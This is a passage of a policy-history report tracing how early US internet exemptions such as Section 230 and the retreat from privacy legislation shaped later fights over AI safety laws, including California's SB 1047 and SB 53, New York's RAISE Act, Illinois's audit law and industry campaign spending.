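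A court soon had to decide how far the protection went. In April 1995, days after the Oklahoma City bombing, an unknown person posted advertisements on America Online (AOL) for T-shirts with jokes about the attack and listed Kenneth Zeran's telephone number. Zeran, who had nothing to do with the shirts, received many abusive calls. According to *Zeran v. America Online, Inc*, a case summary by the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, he complained to AOL repeatedly over four days and later sued it for taking too long to remove the messages.

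Zeran's lawyers compared AOL to a bookshop, which under American law does not have to read every book it sells but can be liable if it keeps selling one it knows is defamatory. In November 1997 a federal appeals court rejected the comparison and ruled that Section 230 protected AOL even after it received a complaint. The judges feared that services facing a possible lawsuit over every message would "severely restrict the number and type of messages posted".

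Section 230 does not mention distributors such as bookshops, and critics thought the court had gone too far. The law journal article *Zeran v. AOL* (1998) argued that Congress had removed only a publisher's liability. But Carome, Jain and Coleman (2010) write in *Fourth Circuit Augments Protections* that courts across the country consistently followed the ruling. Carome had argued the case for AOL, but few critics dispute that description.

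Section 230 was still blocking lawsuits in 2019, when another appeals court upheld the dismissal of a case against the dating app Grindr. Matthew Herrick's former boyfriend had set up fake profiles that sent strangers to Herrick's home and workplace, and Herrick said that Grindr had ignored many complaints. Liability for harm is one of the six safety measures, and Section 230 removed much of it for online services before most of the companies that now benefit from the law were founded.

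Judges have found some limits to the exemption. In 2021 an appeals court let parents sue Snap over a filter that displayed a user's speed, after their sons died in a car crash at more than 100 miles an hour. The parents objected to the company's own design, not to anything a user had posted.

### The 1997 Framework

In July 1997 the White House published *A Framework for Global Electronic Commerce*, a government-wide policy statement. Its main principle was that the private sector should lead. Governments should encourage industry to regulate itself, and avoid new rules that were likely to be out of date by the time they took effect. The White House predicted that online commerce could reach tens of billions of dollars by the turn of the century if governments took a "non-regulatory, market-oriented approach".

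Eighteen federal agencies worked on the Clinton administration's 1997 internet policy document, with advice from many businesses and trade associations, according to a law firm's newsletter, *Administration Calls For No New Tax Or Regulation Of Internet* (1997). Ira Magaziner, the presidential adviser in charge, described it as a commitment by government not to act. President Clinton presented it to an audience made up mostly of computer industry executives (RFE/RL, 1997) and ordered agencies to follow its principles (*Weekly Compilation of Presidential Documents*, 1997). In 1998 the American and Japanese governments jointly endorsed the idea that the private sector should lead.

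The Framework reflected a fear that policy feedback would protect regulation. It called for a worldwide agreement against tariffs on digital goods "before vested interests form to protect those tariffs". In May 1998 the members of the World Trade Organization agreed not to charge duties on electronic transmissions, and they were still renewing that agreement in 2024.

The White House made a weaker commitment on privacy. It preferred self-regulation but promised to "reevaluate this policy" if companies failed to protect people, and warned that collecting information from children might require government action. The next year, at the request of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), Congress passed the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998, which requires websites to get a parent's consent before collecting personal information from a child under 13. The private-sector principle did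 not prevent a binding rule for a group that legislators thought obviously needed protection.

### The FTC asks for a privacy law and changes its mind

The FTC had asked Congress in 1999 to give companies more time to regulate themselves. In early 2000 its staff checked whether they were doing so. They examined a random sample of 335 American commercial websites and 91 of the 100 busiest, and judged them by four long-established practices:

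- **notice:** telling people what information the site collects;
- **choice:** letting them limit how the site uses it;
- **access:** letting them see and correct it;
- **security:** protecting it.

The FTC's *Privacy Online* (2000) gives the results.

| What websites did | Random sample | Busiest sites |
|---|---|---|
| Collected an email address or other personal information | 97% | 99% |
| Posted at least one statement about privacy | 88% | 100% |
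| Met the basic standards for notice and choice | 41% | 60% |
| Followed all four practices, at least in part | 20% | 42% |
| Displayed a seal from a self-regulation scheme | 8% | 45% |

Supporters of self-regulation could point to the second row as a sign of progress, because only 14 per cent of sites had disclosed anything about their practices in 1998. But a statement about privacy may promise very little. In May 2000 the commissioners voted three to two to ask Congress for a law making all four practices compulsory for commercial sites aimed at consumers. Orson Swindle, one of the two who voted against, called the report "embarrassingly flawed" in a *Dissenting Statement*. At a Senate hearing three days after the report came out, most committee members seemed interested in some kind of law, according to FindLaw's *FTC Reverses Course, Recommends Comprehensive Privacy Legislation*.

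The commission based its case partly on growth. It cited one estimate that worries about privacy had cost online shops as much as $2.8 billion in sales in 1999, and another that the loss could reach $18 billion by 2002. It also cited a survey in which 82 per cent of people in online households wanted government to regulate how companies used personal information. As with chemicals in Europe, the growth frame could be used to support a rule as well as to oppose one.

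In October 2001 Timothy Muris, whom President Bush had appointed FTC chairman that year, said in *Remarks at The Privacy 2001 Conference* that it was too soon to conclude that anyone could write a workable privacy law. He argued that a recent law on financial privacy had produced "a blizzard of barely comprehensible privacy notices", that rules for websites alone made little sense when shops also collected information, and that slower growth made it more important to know what a law would cost. He said the country needed "more law enforcement, not more laws", and promised to increase the FTC's spending on privacy by half. Commissioner Sheila Anthony's *Statement* (2001) supported the extra enforcement but objected to dropping the request for legislation, because she thought the private sector as a whole still failed to regulate itself.

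Policy feedback explains this reversal poorly. Online advertising grew about 17-fold between 1996 and 1999, but only to $4.6 billion, and many internet companies had collapsed by the time Muris spoke. A change of president is the simpler explanation. But Muris's reasons resemble those in the 1997 Framework, especially the view that officials should know a rule's costs and benefits before they make it for a young industry.

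Muris did not oppose all new rules. In the same speech, he proposed a national list of people whom telemarketers could not call, and the FTC opened one in 2003. That September, a judge ruled that the agency lacked the authority, and two days later both houses of Congress voted almost unanimously to grant it. Telemarketing was an older and better-established industry than online advertising, but hardly anyone valued the calls. Size does not seem to protect an industry from new rules unless people outside the industry would miss it.

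### Why no general privacy law followed

Congress has never passed a general privacy law. A Senate committee approved one for the internet in 2002, but the full Senate did not vote on it. In July 2022 a House committee approved the American Data Privacy and Protection Act by 53 votes to 2, but the full House did not vote on it either. In 2024 the same committee cancelled its vote on a successor bill.

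The 2022 bill was stronger than the FTC's proposal in one important respect. The FTC wanted websites to tell people what they collected and offer them a choice, while the 2022 bill would also have limited companies to collecting what they needed for specified purposes. This is some evidence against the idea that early choices narrowed the options legislators considered, which should have made the later bills weaker.

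Companies had changed their position too, and by 2022 many of the largest said they wanted a federal privacy law, mainly because states had begun to pass their own. California had done so in 2018, and its voters created a privacy agency two years later. Speaker Nancy Pelosi, who represented San Francisco, objected that the federal bill would replace California's law with weaker protection. Legislators also disagreed over whether individuals should be able to sue.

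Two decades without a federal law had let companies build very large businesses on personal data, while California's law had gained its own defenders, who helped stop a bill that would have protected people in every state. The early decision to wait probably made a general law harder to pass, since in 2000 there were no strong state laws to replace and far less money was at stake. But the main harm was delay, and disagreements over lawsuits and state powers could have defeated a bill even if nobody had promised to let the private sector lead.

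### The 2018 exception to Section 230

In 2018 Congress narrowed Section 230 for the first time, with a law usually called FOSTA. It made it a federal crime to run a website in order to promote prostitution, and allowed states and victims to take legal action against websites over sex trafficking. The Senate passed it 97 to 2 and the House 388 to 25. Technology companies had opposed an earlier version, but their main trade association dropped its opposition after negotiations, and Facebook endorsed the bill. Large companies can more easily afford to check users' posts than small rivals can.

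These votes are evidence that Section 230 could still be amended, but much weaker evidence about whether amending it worked. Congress required the GAO, its auditing office, to examine the results. GAO's *Sex Trafficking* (2021) found that federal prosecutors had used the new crime once by March 2021. Courts had awarded victims nothing under the provision, and the one person who had sought damages had lost. Prosecutors told the auditors that the law was new and that older laws had served them well. They had brought at least 11 cases against people who controlled such websites between 2014 and 2020.

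Section 230 had never protected anyone from federal prosecution. Federal authorities seized Backpage, the largest website for commercial sex, in April 2018, days before the new law took effect. Afterward, many operators moved their sites abroad, and buyers and sellers scattered across other platforms, which made it harder for the police to collect evidence. Because the seizure and the law came in the same month, nobody can say how much of this the law caused.

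*FOSTA in Legal Context* (2021), a law review article, concludes that FOSTA's practical effects were far larger than its legal ones. Some websites closed whole sections to avoid the risk of lawsuits, as Craigslist did with its personal ads. According to Brookings' *The politics of Section 230 reform*, studies suggest that FOSTA probably put sex workers in more danger, because some had to find customers on the street. The closures support the judges' fear in the Zeran case that services would respond to liability by removing too much. FOSTA's effects also gave defenders of Section 230 an argument against the next exception, although Brookings found that Congress had little interest in reviewing the law.

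### Children's online safety bills

The longest-running recent attempt to impose new duties on platforms is the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA). Senators Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, first introduced it in 2022. Its duty of care would require platforms to take reasonable care to prevent features such as endless scrolling from causing certain harms to minors. The Senate passed it by 91 votes to 3 in July 2024, but the House never voted on it.

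On 29 June 2026 the House passed its own package, the KIDS Act, by 267 votes to 117. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The House Passes the KIDS Act* (2026), the House version of KOSA replaces the duty of care with a requirement for "reasonable policies, practices, and procedures" to address listed harms. The FTC and state attorneys general could enforce it. Unlike the cigarette laws, it would let states protect minors more strongly. Blackburn and Blumenthal called the package "a pale imitation of Big Tech accountability" in their *Statement on House Passage of the KIDS Act* (2026). A Senate committee approved the stronger version in August, but the two chambers had still not agreed in October, according to Roll Call's *Houchin looks to push kids social media ban in lame duck* (2026).

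This record fits policy feedback, since very large companies would have to redesign popular products and the House removed the part that would cost them most. But the package also has opponents outside the industry. In *The House Passed The KIDS Act—The Senate Should Reject It*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, McKinney (2026) writes that the package "seeks to control Americans' web browsing and private messaging". Checking children's ages usually means checking adults' ages too, and courts have struck down some such rules as limits on free speech. Bills about online speech would face the free speech objection whatever frame had prevailed in 1996.

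The exemption has also created opponents. Parents whose children came to harm online have campaigned for KOSA for years. At a Senate hearing in November 2026, survivors described how adults had exploited children on the gaming platform Roblox. Mollenkamp (2026) reports in *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation* that senators had attached a bill to the annual defence bill that would let more victims sue platforms that knowingly or recklessly helped an abuser. Two senators had also proposed to stop companies from forcing such cases into private arbitration. The law professor Myriam Gilles told the hearing that without such a ban, a new right to sue would do victims little good. Neither bill had become law by then.

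The unfinished dispute over internet regulation has also become a bargaining tool in the dispute over AI. In June 2026 the White House offered to support KOSA and other online safety laws if Congress blocked state AI laws, according to *White House offers to trade state AI preemption* (Stan, 2026). *The kids' online safety push gets more complicated* (Axios, 2026) reported that child safety groups disliked the idea of overriding states, and that White House officials disagreed among themselves about how far to go. The administration could offer this trade because Congress had not settled how to protect children online.

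### How Europe started

The European Union adopted a Data Protection Directive in October 1995, a few months before Congress passed Section 230. The directive declared privacy a fundamental right. Companies needed a legal reason to use personal data and could not freely send it to countries with weak protection, and each member state needed an independent authority to enforce the rules. The directive also had an economic purpose, since common rules would let data move between member states.

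| | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy in the 1990s | Self-regulation, with a law for children under 13 | General law from 1995 |
| Privacy since | Laws in about 20 states, none for the whole country | Stronger general law, in force since 2018, with fines of up to 4% of worldwide sales |
| Users' illegal posts, early rule | Service protected even after a complaint | Service protected until it knows of the post, and then only if it acts quickly (2000) |
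| Users' illegal posts, later rule | Exception for sex trafficking (2018) | Protection kept, but the largest platforms must assess risks and pay for outside audits (2022) |

European legislators strengthened their early rules step by step, as policy feedback would predict. The 1995 directive created officials whose job was to protect privacy, and they argued for a stronger law. The EU's liability rule, much like the one Zeran's lawyers had wanted, was a conditional exemption, and it was easier to add duties to that than to an almost complete exemption. European pressure also reached American companies. In 2001 Muris promised to act against those that broke privacy promises they had made to receive European data.

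The comparison cannot separate the effect of the early frame from other causes. Europeans cared about data protection long before the internet became a business, and the German state of Hesse passed a law on it in 1970. Europe also had few large internet companies of its own, so the industry had fewer local workers and shareholders to defend it. But the lack of large companies may also be a result of the strict rules.

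### Whether the exemptions were worth their cost

In *How Law Made Silicon Valley* (2014), Anupam Chander argues that American judges and legislators in the 1990s deliberately gave internet companies more freedom over copyright, users' posts and personal data than European and Asian companies had, and that this helps explain why Americans built most of the leading services. Internet companies faced legal risks abroad. In 2010, for example, an Italian court convicted three Google executives over a user-uploaded video of a disabled boy being bullied, although an appeals court later cleared them.

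Jeff Kosseff's book *The Twenty-Six Words That Created the Internet* (2019) makes a similar argument about Section 230. Sites such as Wikipedia and Yelp depend on contributions from millions of strangers and could hardly operate in their present form if each contribution might lead to a lawsuit. Requiring sites to act on complaints would not solve this. If a restaurant threatens to sue over a bad review, the site will delete the review even if every word is true, because it earns a fraction of a cent from the review and defending it could cost tens of thousands of dollars. Kosseff describes people whom Section 230 left without any remedy but still judges that the law has done more good than harm.

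The argument is strong for some protection, but weaker for protection as broad as the court gave AOL. Since 1998, American copyright law has required services to remove material after a valid complaint, and YouTube grew under that rule. People do, however, use false complaints to remove legitimate videos. Besides favorable law, American companies had investors with more money to risk and a huge market that shared one language.

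Even if Chander and Kosseff are right, the exemptions may have constrained later rules. Suppose an exemption makes possible services worth $200 billion a year and causes $40 billion a year of harm. It is worth having, since people are $160 billion a year better off. Someone then proposes an amendment that would prevent half the harm and cost $5 billion a year in lost services. People would be another $15 billion a year better off, but the companies that would lose the $5 billion defeat the amendment. A fair assessment of the original exemption has to compare it both with having no exemption and with the improved version that its defenders blocked.

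Congress could have kept the benefits at less risk by giving Section 230 an expiry date, which would have required a new vote to renew it once the effects were clearer. But companies might then have invested less, because they could not have counted on the protection lasting.

### What now depends on AI

AI companies do not clearly have an exemption like Section 230. A chatbot's answer comes from the company's own model, so it is hard to call it information from someone else, and both Cox and Wyden have said that their law does not cover such answers. But a general lack of rules can also create its own defenders, and far more money was at stake in AI by 2026 than in the internet when the FTC asked for a privacy law.

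Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026) puts planned capital spending for 2026 at about $220 billion for Amazon, up to $205 billion for Alphabet, about $170 billion for Microsoft and up to $145 billion for Meta. The total is up to $740 billion, compared with about $410 billion in 2025. Some of this spending would have happened without AI, but AI data centres account for most of the increase.

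Anthropic sold about $81 billion of shares in November 2026, and investors valued it at roughly $1.75 trillion after the first day of trading, according to the Associated Press report *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta are among the largest companies in American share indexes, so millions of people with ordinary retirement savings have a stake in AI without having chosen to.

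Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic were together earning revenue at a rate of $100 billion a year by July. Much of this comes from companies that use the models in their products or daily work, and a rule that delayed a model or forced its withdrawal would disrupt them too.

Dependence of this kind should make some safety measures much harder to pass than others. Publishing a safety plan costs little compared with these sums, but giving officials the power to block a model could leave expensive equipment underused. If a company has $100 billion of computers that lose a fifth of their value each year, leaving them completely idle for eight weeks would cost it about $3 billion. The real loss would be smaller because the company could keep selling its older models, but its lobbyists could still cite the larger figure to legislators. AI companies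 and investors already pay for campaign groups.

The people and businesses that depend on AI companies may be less loyal than those that depend on internet platforms. People stay on a social network because their friends use it, but a business can often switch from one company's model to another's within weeks. It may therefore care little about a rule that affects only one supplier. Shareholders could also lose heavily from an accident, which gives them a reason to want outside checks.

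A safety rule would gain defenders in the same way. If a law required outside audits, auditors would earn their living from it, and companies that had already paid to comply would want new competitors to pay too. European data protection offices and California's privacy agency both later defended the laws that created them. Whether people come to depend first on an exemption or on a rule could matter a good deal, and in AI, investment came before safety rules.

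## What happened to proposed AI safety rules in the United States, 2023 to mid-2026

American officials and legislators proposed all six safety measures between 2023 and mid-2026. Published safety plans, incident reporting and outside audits became law in at least one state. No legislature enacted a minimum set of tests before release, new liability for harm or official power to block a model. The measures that leave companies in control did best, which is what we would expect from either early framing or ordinary lobbying. The reasons officials gave, and the stage at which each failed measure was dropped, help to separate the two explanations.

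The main proposals were President Biden's 2023 executive order, two California bills (SB 1047 and its successor, SB 53), New York's RAISE Act, Illinois's SB 315 and a draft bill that members of the US House of Representatives published in June 2026. Governors Gavin Newsom of California and Kathy Hochul of New York decided the outcome of the first three state bills. Both are Democrats, as were most legislators in their states.

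| Measure | Where officials proposed it | What became of it by July 2026 | Reason officials gave for rejecting or weakening it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety plans | All the state bills; House draft | Law in California, New York and Illinois | Newsom: SB 1047 covered only the largest models |
| Incident reporting | All the state bills; House draft | Law in California (15 days) and New York (72 hours) | None for California's narrower definition of an incident |
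| Outside audits | SB 1047; drafts of SB 53 and RAISE; SB 315; House draft | Dropped in California and New York; law in Illinois, starting in 2028 | None for SB 53 |
| Testing before release | 2023 order (sharing results); SB 1047; RAISE | Trump revoked the order; California and New York make companies describe their own assessments | Trump's adviser: the order held companies back against China. Newsom: SB 1047 was too strict on low-risk uses |
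| Liability for harm | SB 1047 (lawsuits by the state) | Vetoed; lawsuits under older laws remain possible | None specific to liability |
| Official power to block a model | SB 1047 and RAISE (a ban on unreasonably dangerous releases) | Vetoed in California; removed in New York | Hochul: the duties in RAISE were not specific enough |

### The 2023 executive order and its revocation

In 2023, people in Washington took seriously the idea that government should be able to block AI models. In May, Sam Altman of OpenAI suggested at a Senate hearing that an agency should license the most capable models and be able to withdraw the licence. In September, Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, published an outline for a law that would create a licensing body. Neither chamber of Congress ever voted on such a law.

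Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 used the Defense Production Act to make companies tell the government when they trained very large models and share the results of their safety tests. It did not let officials stop a release. The Commerce Department proposed a rule in September 2024 to put these reports on a regular schedule, but had not finalized it when Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

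David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, cited DeepSeek's new model to defend revoking Biden's AI order, which he said had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same", according to Transformer. But the Republican platform had promised in July 2024 to repeal the order, which it said hindered innovation, so DeepSeek can't have been the reason. Trump also revoked dozens of Biden's other orders in the same document, on subjects from climate to immigration. The change of party explains the revocation better than anything else, and revoking the order was easy because an executive order lasts only as long as the president wants it to.

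### SB 1047 and the arguments against it

State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 was the first American bill to combine all six measures, although two of them were in weak versions. According to the final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), it applied to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations, at a computing cost of more than $100 million. Biden's order had used the same number of calculations. A developer's duties came in stages:

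1. Before training, it had to protect the model against theft, make sure it could shut the model down, and publish a safety plan with any trade secrets removed.
2. Before release, it had to assess whether the model could cause or enable a "critical harm", and keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests.
3. It could not release the model if there was an unreasonable risk of such a harm.
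4. From 2026 it had to hire an outside auditor every year, and it had to report safety incidents within 72 hours.

Critical harms included mass casualties from a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. The state attorney general could have sued for damages or asked a court to order a company to stop, but people injured by a model would have gained no new right to sue. The bill would not have required any official to approve a model in advance. A new Board of Frontier Models would have approved only changes to the bill's coverage and to its rules for auditors.

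The AI companies were divided over the bill, according to a comparison by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter AI rules. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed it. Anthropic first asked for changes, and after legislators softened several provisions in response, its head, Dario Amodei, told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, supported the bill.

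Opponents of SB 1047 used both of the industry's frames. In its *Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce called the bill "premature" and AI "foundational to America's economic growth". The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI", according to Transformer. Opponents also said that the technical requirements and possible fines would stifle innovation and global competitiveness (Fortune, 2024).

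OpenAI (2024) used the race frame in its letter to Wiener mainly to argue for federal rather than state regulation. It wrote that chemical, biological and nuclear dangers were matters of national security that federal agencies should handle, and that a single federal framework would help America keep its advantage over "countries like China". But Congress had passed no safety rules for these models, and the bills that OpenAI said it supported dealt with a government testing institute, research computers and education, so leaving regulation to Washington would have given companies few binding duties. Wiener replied that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", as Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024) reported. He was nearly right, since OpenAI objected to state enforcement and warned of the effects on industry but did not dispute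 any particular test or safeguard.

OpenAI also warned that engineers and entrepreneurs would leave California. It quoted Zoe Lofgren, a Democratic congresswoman from the San Francisco Bay Area, who called innovation the "economic engine that drives California's prosperity". However, the bill did not apply only to companies based in California, so a developer that moved to Texas would presumably still have had to comply if it kept selling its models to Californians.

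Lofgren and the former House speaker Nancy Pelosi, both Democrats, opposed the bill, so party does not explain well what happened next. The encyclopedia article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* reports that the Assembly passed the bill 48 to 16 and the Senate 30 to 9. The Democratic governor then had to side with either most of his party's state legislators or some of its best-known members of Congress.

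### The reasons for the veto

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) rejected the industry's strongest claims. He disagreed with "those who say there's no problem here to solve" and wrote that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. He did not mention China. Michigan Public (2024) described a "global AI race" in its report on the veto, but the reporter supplied that context.

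Newsom made three main objections:

- A law that covered only the most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous.
- The bill ignored how people used a model, and so applied strict standards to even basic functions.
- Regulation should follow "empirical evidence and science", and the methods for dealing with catastrophic risk were still changing quickly.

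Newsom's veto message mentioned innovation mostly in passing, in a clause about the "potential expense of curtailing the very innovation" that serves the public. But it may not have included all his concerns. Twelve days earlier, he had told a technology conference that he was worried about a chilling effect on developers, especially those who publish their models openly. He also began the message by noting that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies.

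Judging by the law he signed exactly a year later, Newsom probably objected more to how strict SB 1047 was than to which models it covered. That law, SB 53, also covers only models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations, and most of its duties apply only to companies with revenue above $500 million. If Newsom's main worry had been dangerous small models, SB 53 should have troubled him more than SB 1047. But SB 53 requires no audits, does not ban dangerous releases, and sets much smaller fines.

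His third objection holds up better, because in 2024 there was no settled way to test whether a model could cause mass casualties. But under the distinction Casper and colleagues draw, this was a reason to postpone the ban on unreasonably risky releases, not incident reporting. The bill's defects can therefore explain part of the veto.

The effects of money and framing are harder to separate. The San Francisco Public Press counted 165 companies and organisations that had registered opposition, which shows how well organised the opponents were but not whether they influenced Newsom. He had reason to protect an industry his state depends on, whether or not anyone had framed AI as a source of growth. Framing probably helped most by giving Democrats such as Lofgren a public reason to oppose a safety bill from their own party.

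### What SB 53 left out

Newsom asked a group of experts for advice, and they published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025. It favoured transparency, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and independent risk assessment. Wiener rewrote SB 53 to follow it. In July an Assembly committee added outside audits and approved the bill 9–0 over objections from technology companies, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025).

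The audits were gone about seven weeks later. An official analysis, the California Legislature's *SB 53 Senate Third Reading* (2025), lists 13 recent changes, mostly in the companies' favour. The bill's authors:

- dropped audits, which would have started in 2030;
- cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million;
- raised the revenue at which a company faces the full set of duties from $100 million to $500 million;
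- took away the attorney general's power to update the bill's coverage, and asked the state's technology department for annual advice instead;
- limited some kinds of incident report to events that caused actual harm;
- removed contractors from the whistleblower protections;
- barred cities and counties from making their own rules on these models.

The final law narrowed incident reporting in a way that could matter a good deal. The July draft required a company to report the theft of a model's weights if it could lead to safety risks, but the final law requires a report only if the theft results in death or injury. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, which sponsored the bill, told the Public Press that someone with full control of a stolen model could train its safeguards away. A warning would be much less useful after someone had been hurt.

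No official explained why the audits were removed from SB 53. Like other bills with significant costs, it went to an appropriations committee that deliberates in secret. It came out weaker at the end of August, and legislators weakened it again on 5 September. Wiener's spokesman said the changes followed discussions with the governor's office, technology companies, campaigners, safety experts and academics. When the Public Press asked who had made particular edits and why, Wiener's staff said they were "unable to answer these questions".

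Lobbying and the fear of another veto fit the timing of the audit requirement's removal better than technical unreadiness or the growth frame. Technical unreadiness is a poor explanation because auditors would have had more than four years to prepare and the governor's own experts had supported independent assessment. The growth frame had not made audits unthinkable, since a committee had just added them unanimously. Three business groups, the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, thanked legislators for "improvements made to the bill", although they still opposed it.

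These groups argued that SB 53 should cover small developers as well as large ones, and cited the Chinese company DeepSeek as proof that a company without large revenues could build a powerful model. Sacks, by contrast, had used DeepSeek to argue for fewer rules in the dispute over Biden's order. The business groups may have wanted wider coverage in principle, or they may have known that a bill covering small firms would attract many more opponents.

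The influence of framing is clearer in how supporters defended the bill. A Republican legislator asked at a hearing how anyone could know that it would not stifle innovation. Wiener, who wrote the bill, answered that safety was "in the interest of innovation", because a disaster would provoke a much harsher reaction, and called the bill "very light touch". Even he accepted that a safety rule had to be good for growth. This probably made light rules easier to defend than strict ones, but it can't explain why the bill lost its audit requirement between July and September, when the terms of the debate had hardly changed.

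Anthropic supported the final version of SB 53, writing that the bill would formalise what Anthropic and several competitors already did. It also wrote that without a law, competition could tempt companies to cut back their safety programmes. The Assembly passed SB 53 by 57 votes to 7 and the Senate by 29 to 8, and Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025. Fewer than half as many Assembly members voted against it as had voted against SB 1047. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that the law makes developers assess the risks of models they use only internally, which the public would otherwise know nothing about.

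### New York follows California

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, before SB 53 became law. The first draft included outside audits and whistleblower protection, but legislators removed both, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The bill still went further than SB 53 later did. It banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and required developers to keep detailed test results and put safeguards in place, as Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026) explains.

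According to the Future of Life Institute, trade groups whose members or founders include Google and Meta urged Governor Kathy Hochul to veto New York's RAISE Act, saying it would restrict innovation and conflict with federal policy. Hochul used a procedure particular to New York, in which the governor signs a bill after legislators promise to amend it. In negotiating the amendments, she first proposed text almost identical to California's AI safety law, according to City & State (2025). She signed the bill in December 2025 and the amendments in March 2026.

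| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE as passed in June 2025 | RAISE as amended | House draft, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside audits | Every year | No | No | No | Yes |
| Ban on unreasonably risky releases | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 15 days |
| Maximum fine | 10% of the computing cost of training, for a first violation that caused or threatened harm | $1 million | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million a day |

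For a model that cost $1 billion in computing power to train, the maximum fine for a first violation would have been $100 million under SB 1047, compared with $1 million under SB 53 or the amended RAISE Act.

Hochul's stated reason was vague drafting. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her memorandum on the bill, in which she objected to broad duties "without adequate specificity". This is a fair criticism of the ban. Nobody knows how likely a catastrophe must be before the risk counts as unreasonable, and a company could not be sure in advance whether a court would agree with its judgement. But legislators deleted the ban when they could have fixed this problem by specifying the tests a model must pass.

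Hochul also wanted uniformity. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) quotes her saying that the law built on California's and created "a unified benchmark" for the leading technology states. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the two laws now require the same published plans and the same reports on new models. This is the clearest case in the record of an early choice limiting a later one. California's legislators settled for a weaker law in September, and by December New York was using that compromise as its starting point, although its legislature had already passed a stronger bill. The compromise lasted because it was an enacted text that another governor could copy, regardless of the framing behind it.

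New York kept some differences from California's law. Companies still have 72 hours to report an incident, and the act created an office within the state's financial regulator that can write further rules. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes some of the act's provisions as a marked departure from California's. The power to write rules could prove the most important difference, because officials could make the duties more specific without a new vote.

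### Illinois requires audits

Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026. It is the first state law to require large AI developers to undergo annual independent audits, beginning in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audit requirement had failed in both California and New York, and California had dropped it less than a year before Illinois enacted it.

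Illinois helps test the explanations because the same party governed all three states and the growth and race frames were national. If those frames had ruled out audits, Illinois should have rejected audits too. The industry's presence differs much more between the states. Most of the leading developers are based in California, and New York has a large technology sector, but none of the best-known developers is based in Illinois, so its governor had less to lose. This suggests that local economic interests influenced what passed more than the frames did.

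Three states are too few to settle the matter. Illinois acted last, when California's law was already in force, which may have made a further step easier. Illinois also had experience with AI rules, including its 2019 law on AI in job interviews.

### Campaign spending

In August 2025, companies and investors began spending heavily on election campaigns about AI policy. Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz launched Leading the Future, a super PAC, which may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money directly to candidates. According to Transformer, it raised more than $100 million, and it opposes policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority". Meta launched two super PACs, one of them for California. The American Edge Project, which Meta funds, ran advertisements about an AI race with China, and its chief executive argued that a patchwork of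 state laws would help China get ahead.

Another group, Innovation Council Action, said in spring 2026 that it planned to spend $100 million to oppose AI regulation. *Inside the Massive Advocacy Blitz to Set AI Regulations* (Mitchell, 2026) names Sacks among its backers. On the other side, a new child safety group was spending at least $10 million (Mitchell, 2026), and Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports AI safeguards. Opponents of regulation thus had several times as much money, though the $100 million was a planned figure and may not all have been spent.

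Campaign spending can't explain the veto of SB 1047, which came 11 months before Leading the Future existed. It could have influenced SB 53, since the super PACs appeared in the same weeks as the amendments and legislators can respond to the threat of spending before a group buys any advertisements. But money didn't decide the outcome everywhere. The Illinois legislature passed its audit requirement after the groups had raised their largest sums, and New York enacted a law while they were opposing such laws.

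These groups also show why it is so hard to separate money from framing, because much of their spending promoted the race frame. Voters don't seem to have been asking for that frame. Mitchell cites a poll in which more than 80 per cent of likely voters wanted government guardrails on AI, and only 10 per cent agreed that companies should innovate without restrictions. The groups therefore had a reason to talk about China and jobs when their aim was to stop particular laws.

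### Attempts to override the states

Companies had lost some disputes in state capitals, which gave them more reason to ask Congress to stop states from regulating AI at all. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have blocked most state and local AI regulation for ten years. Google, Meta and OpenAI had already asked for federal preemption, but Anthropic lobbied against the ban, according to the Future of Life Institute. Senator Ted Cruz led the Senate effort to keep a version of the ban.

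On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* reports that the vote came after a last-minute compromise collapsed. Senator Marsha Blackburn had negotiated a shorter ban that exempted some children's safety laws, then withdrew her support. Seventeen Republican governors had also objected to Congress overriding their states.

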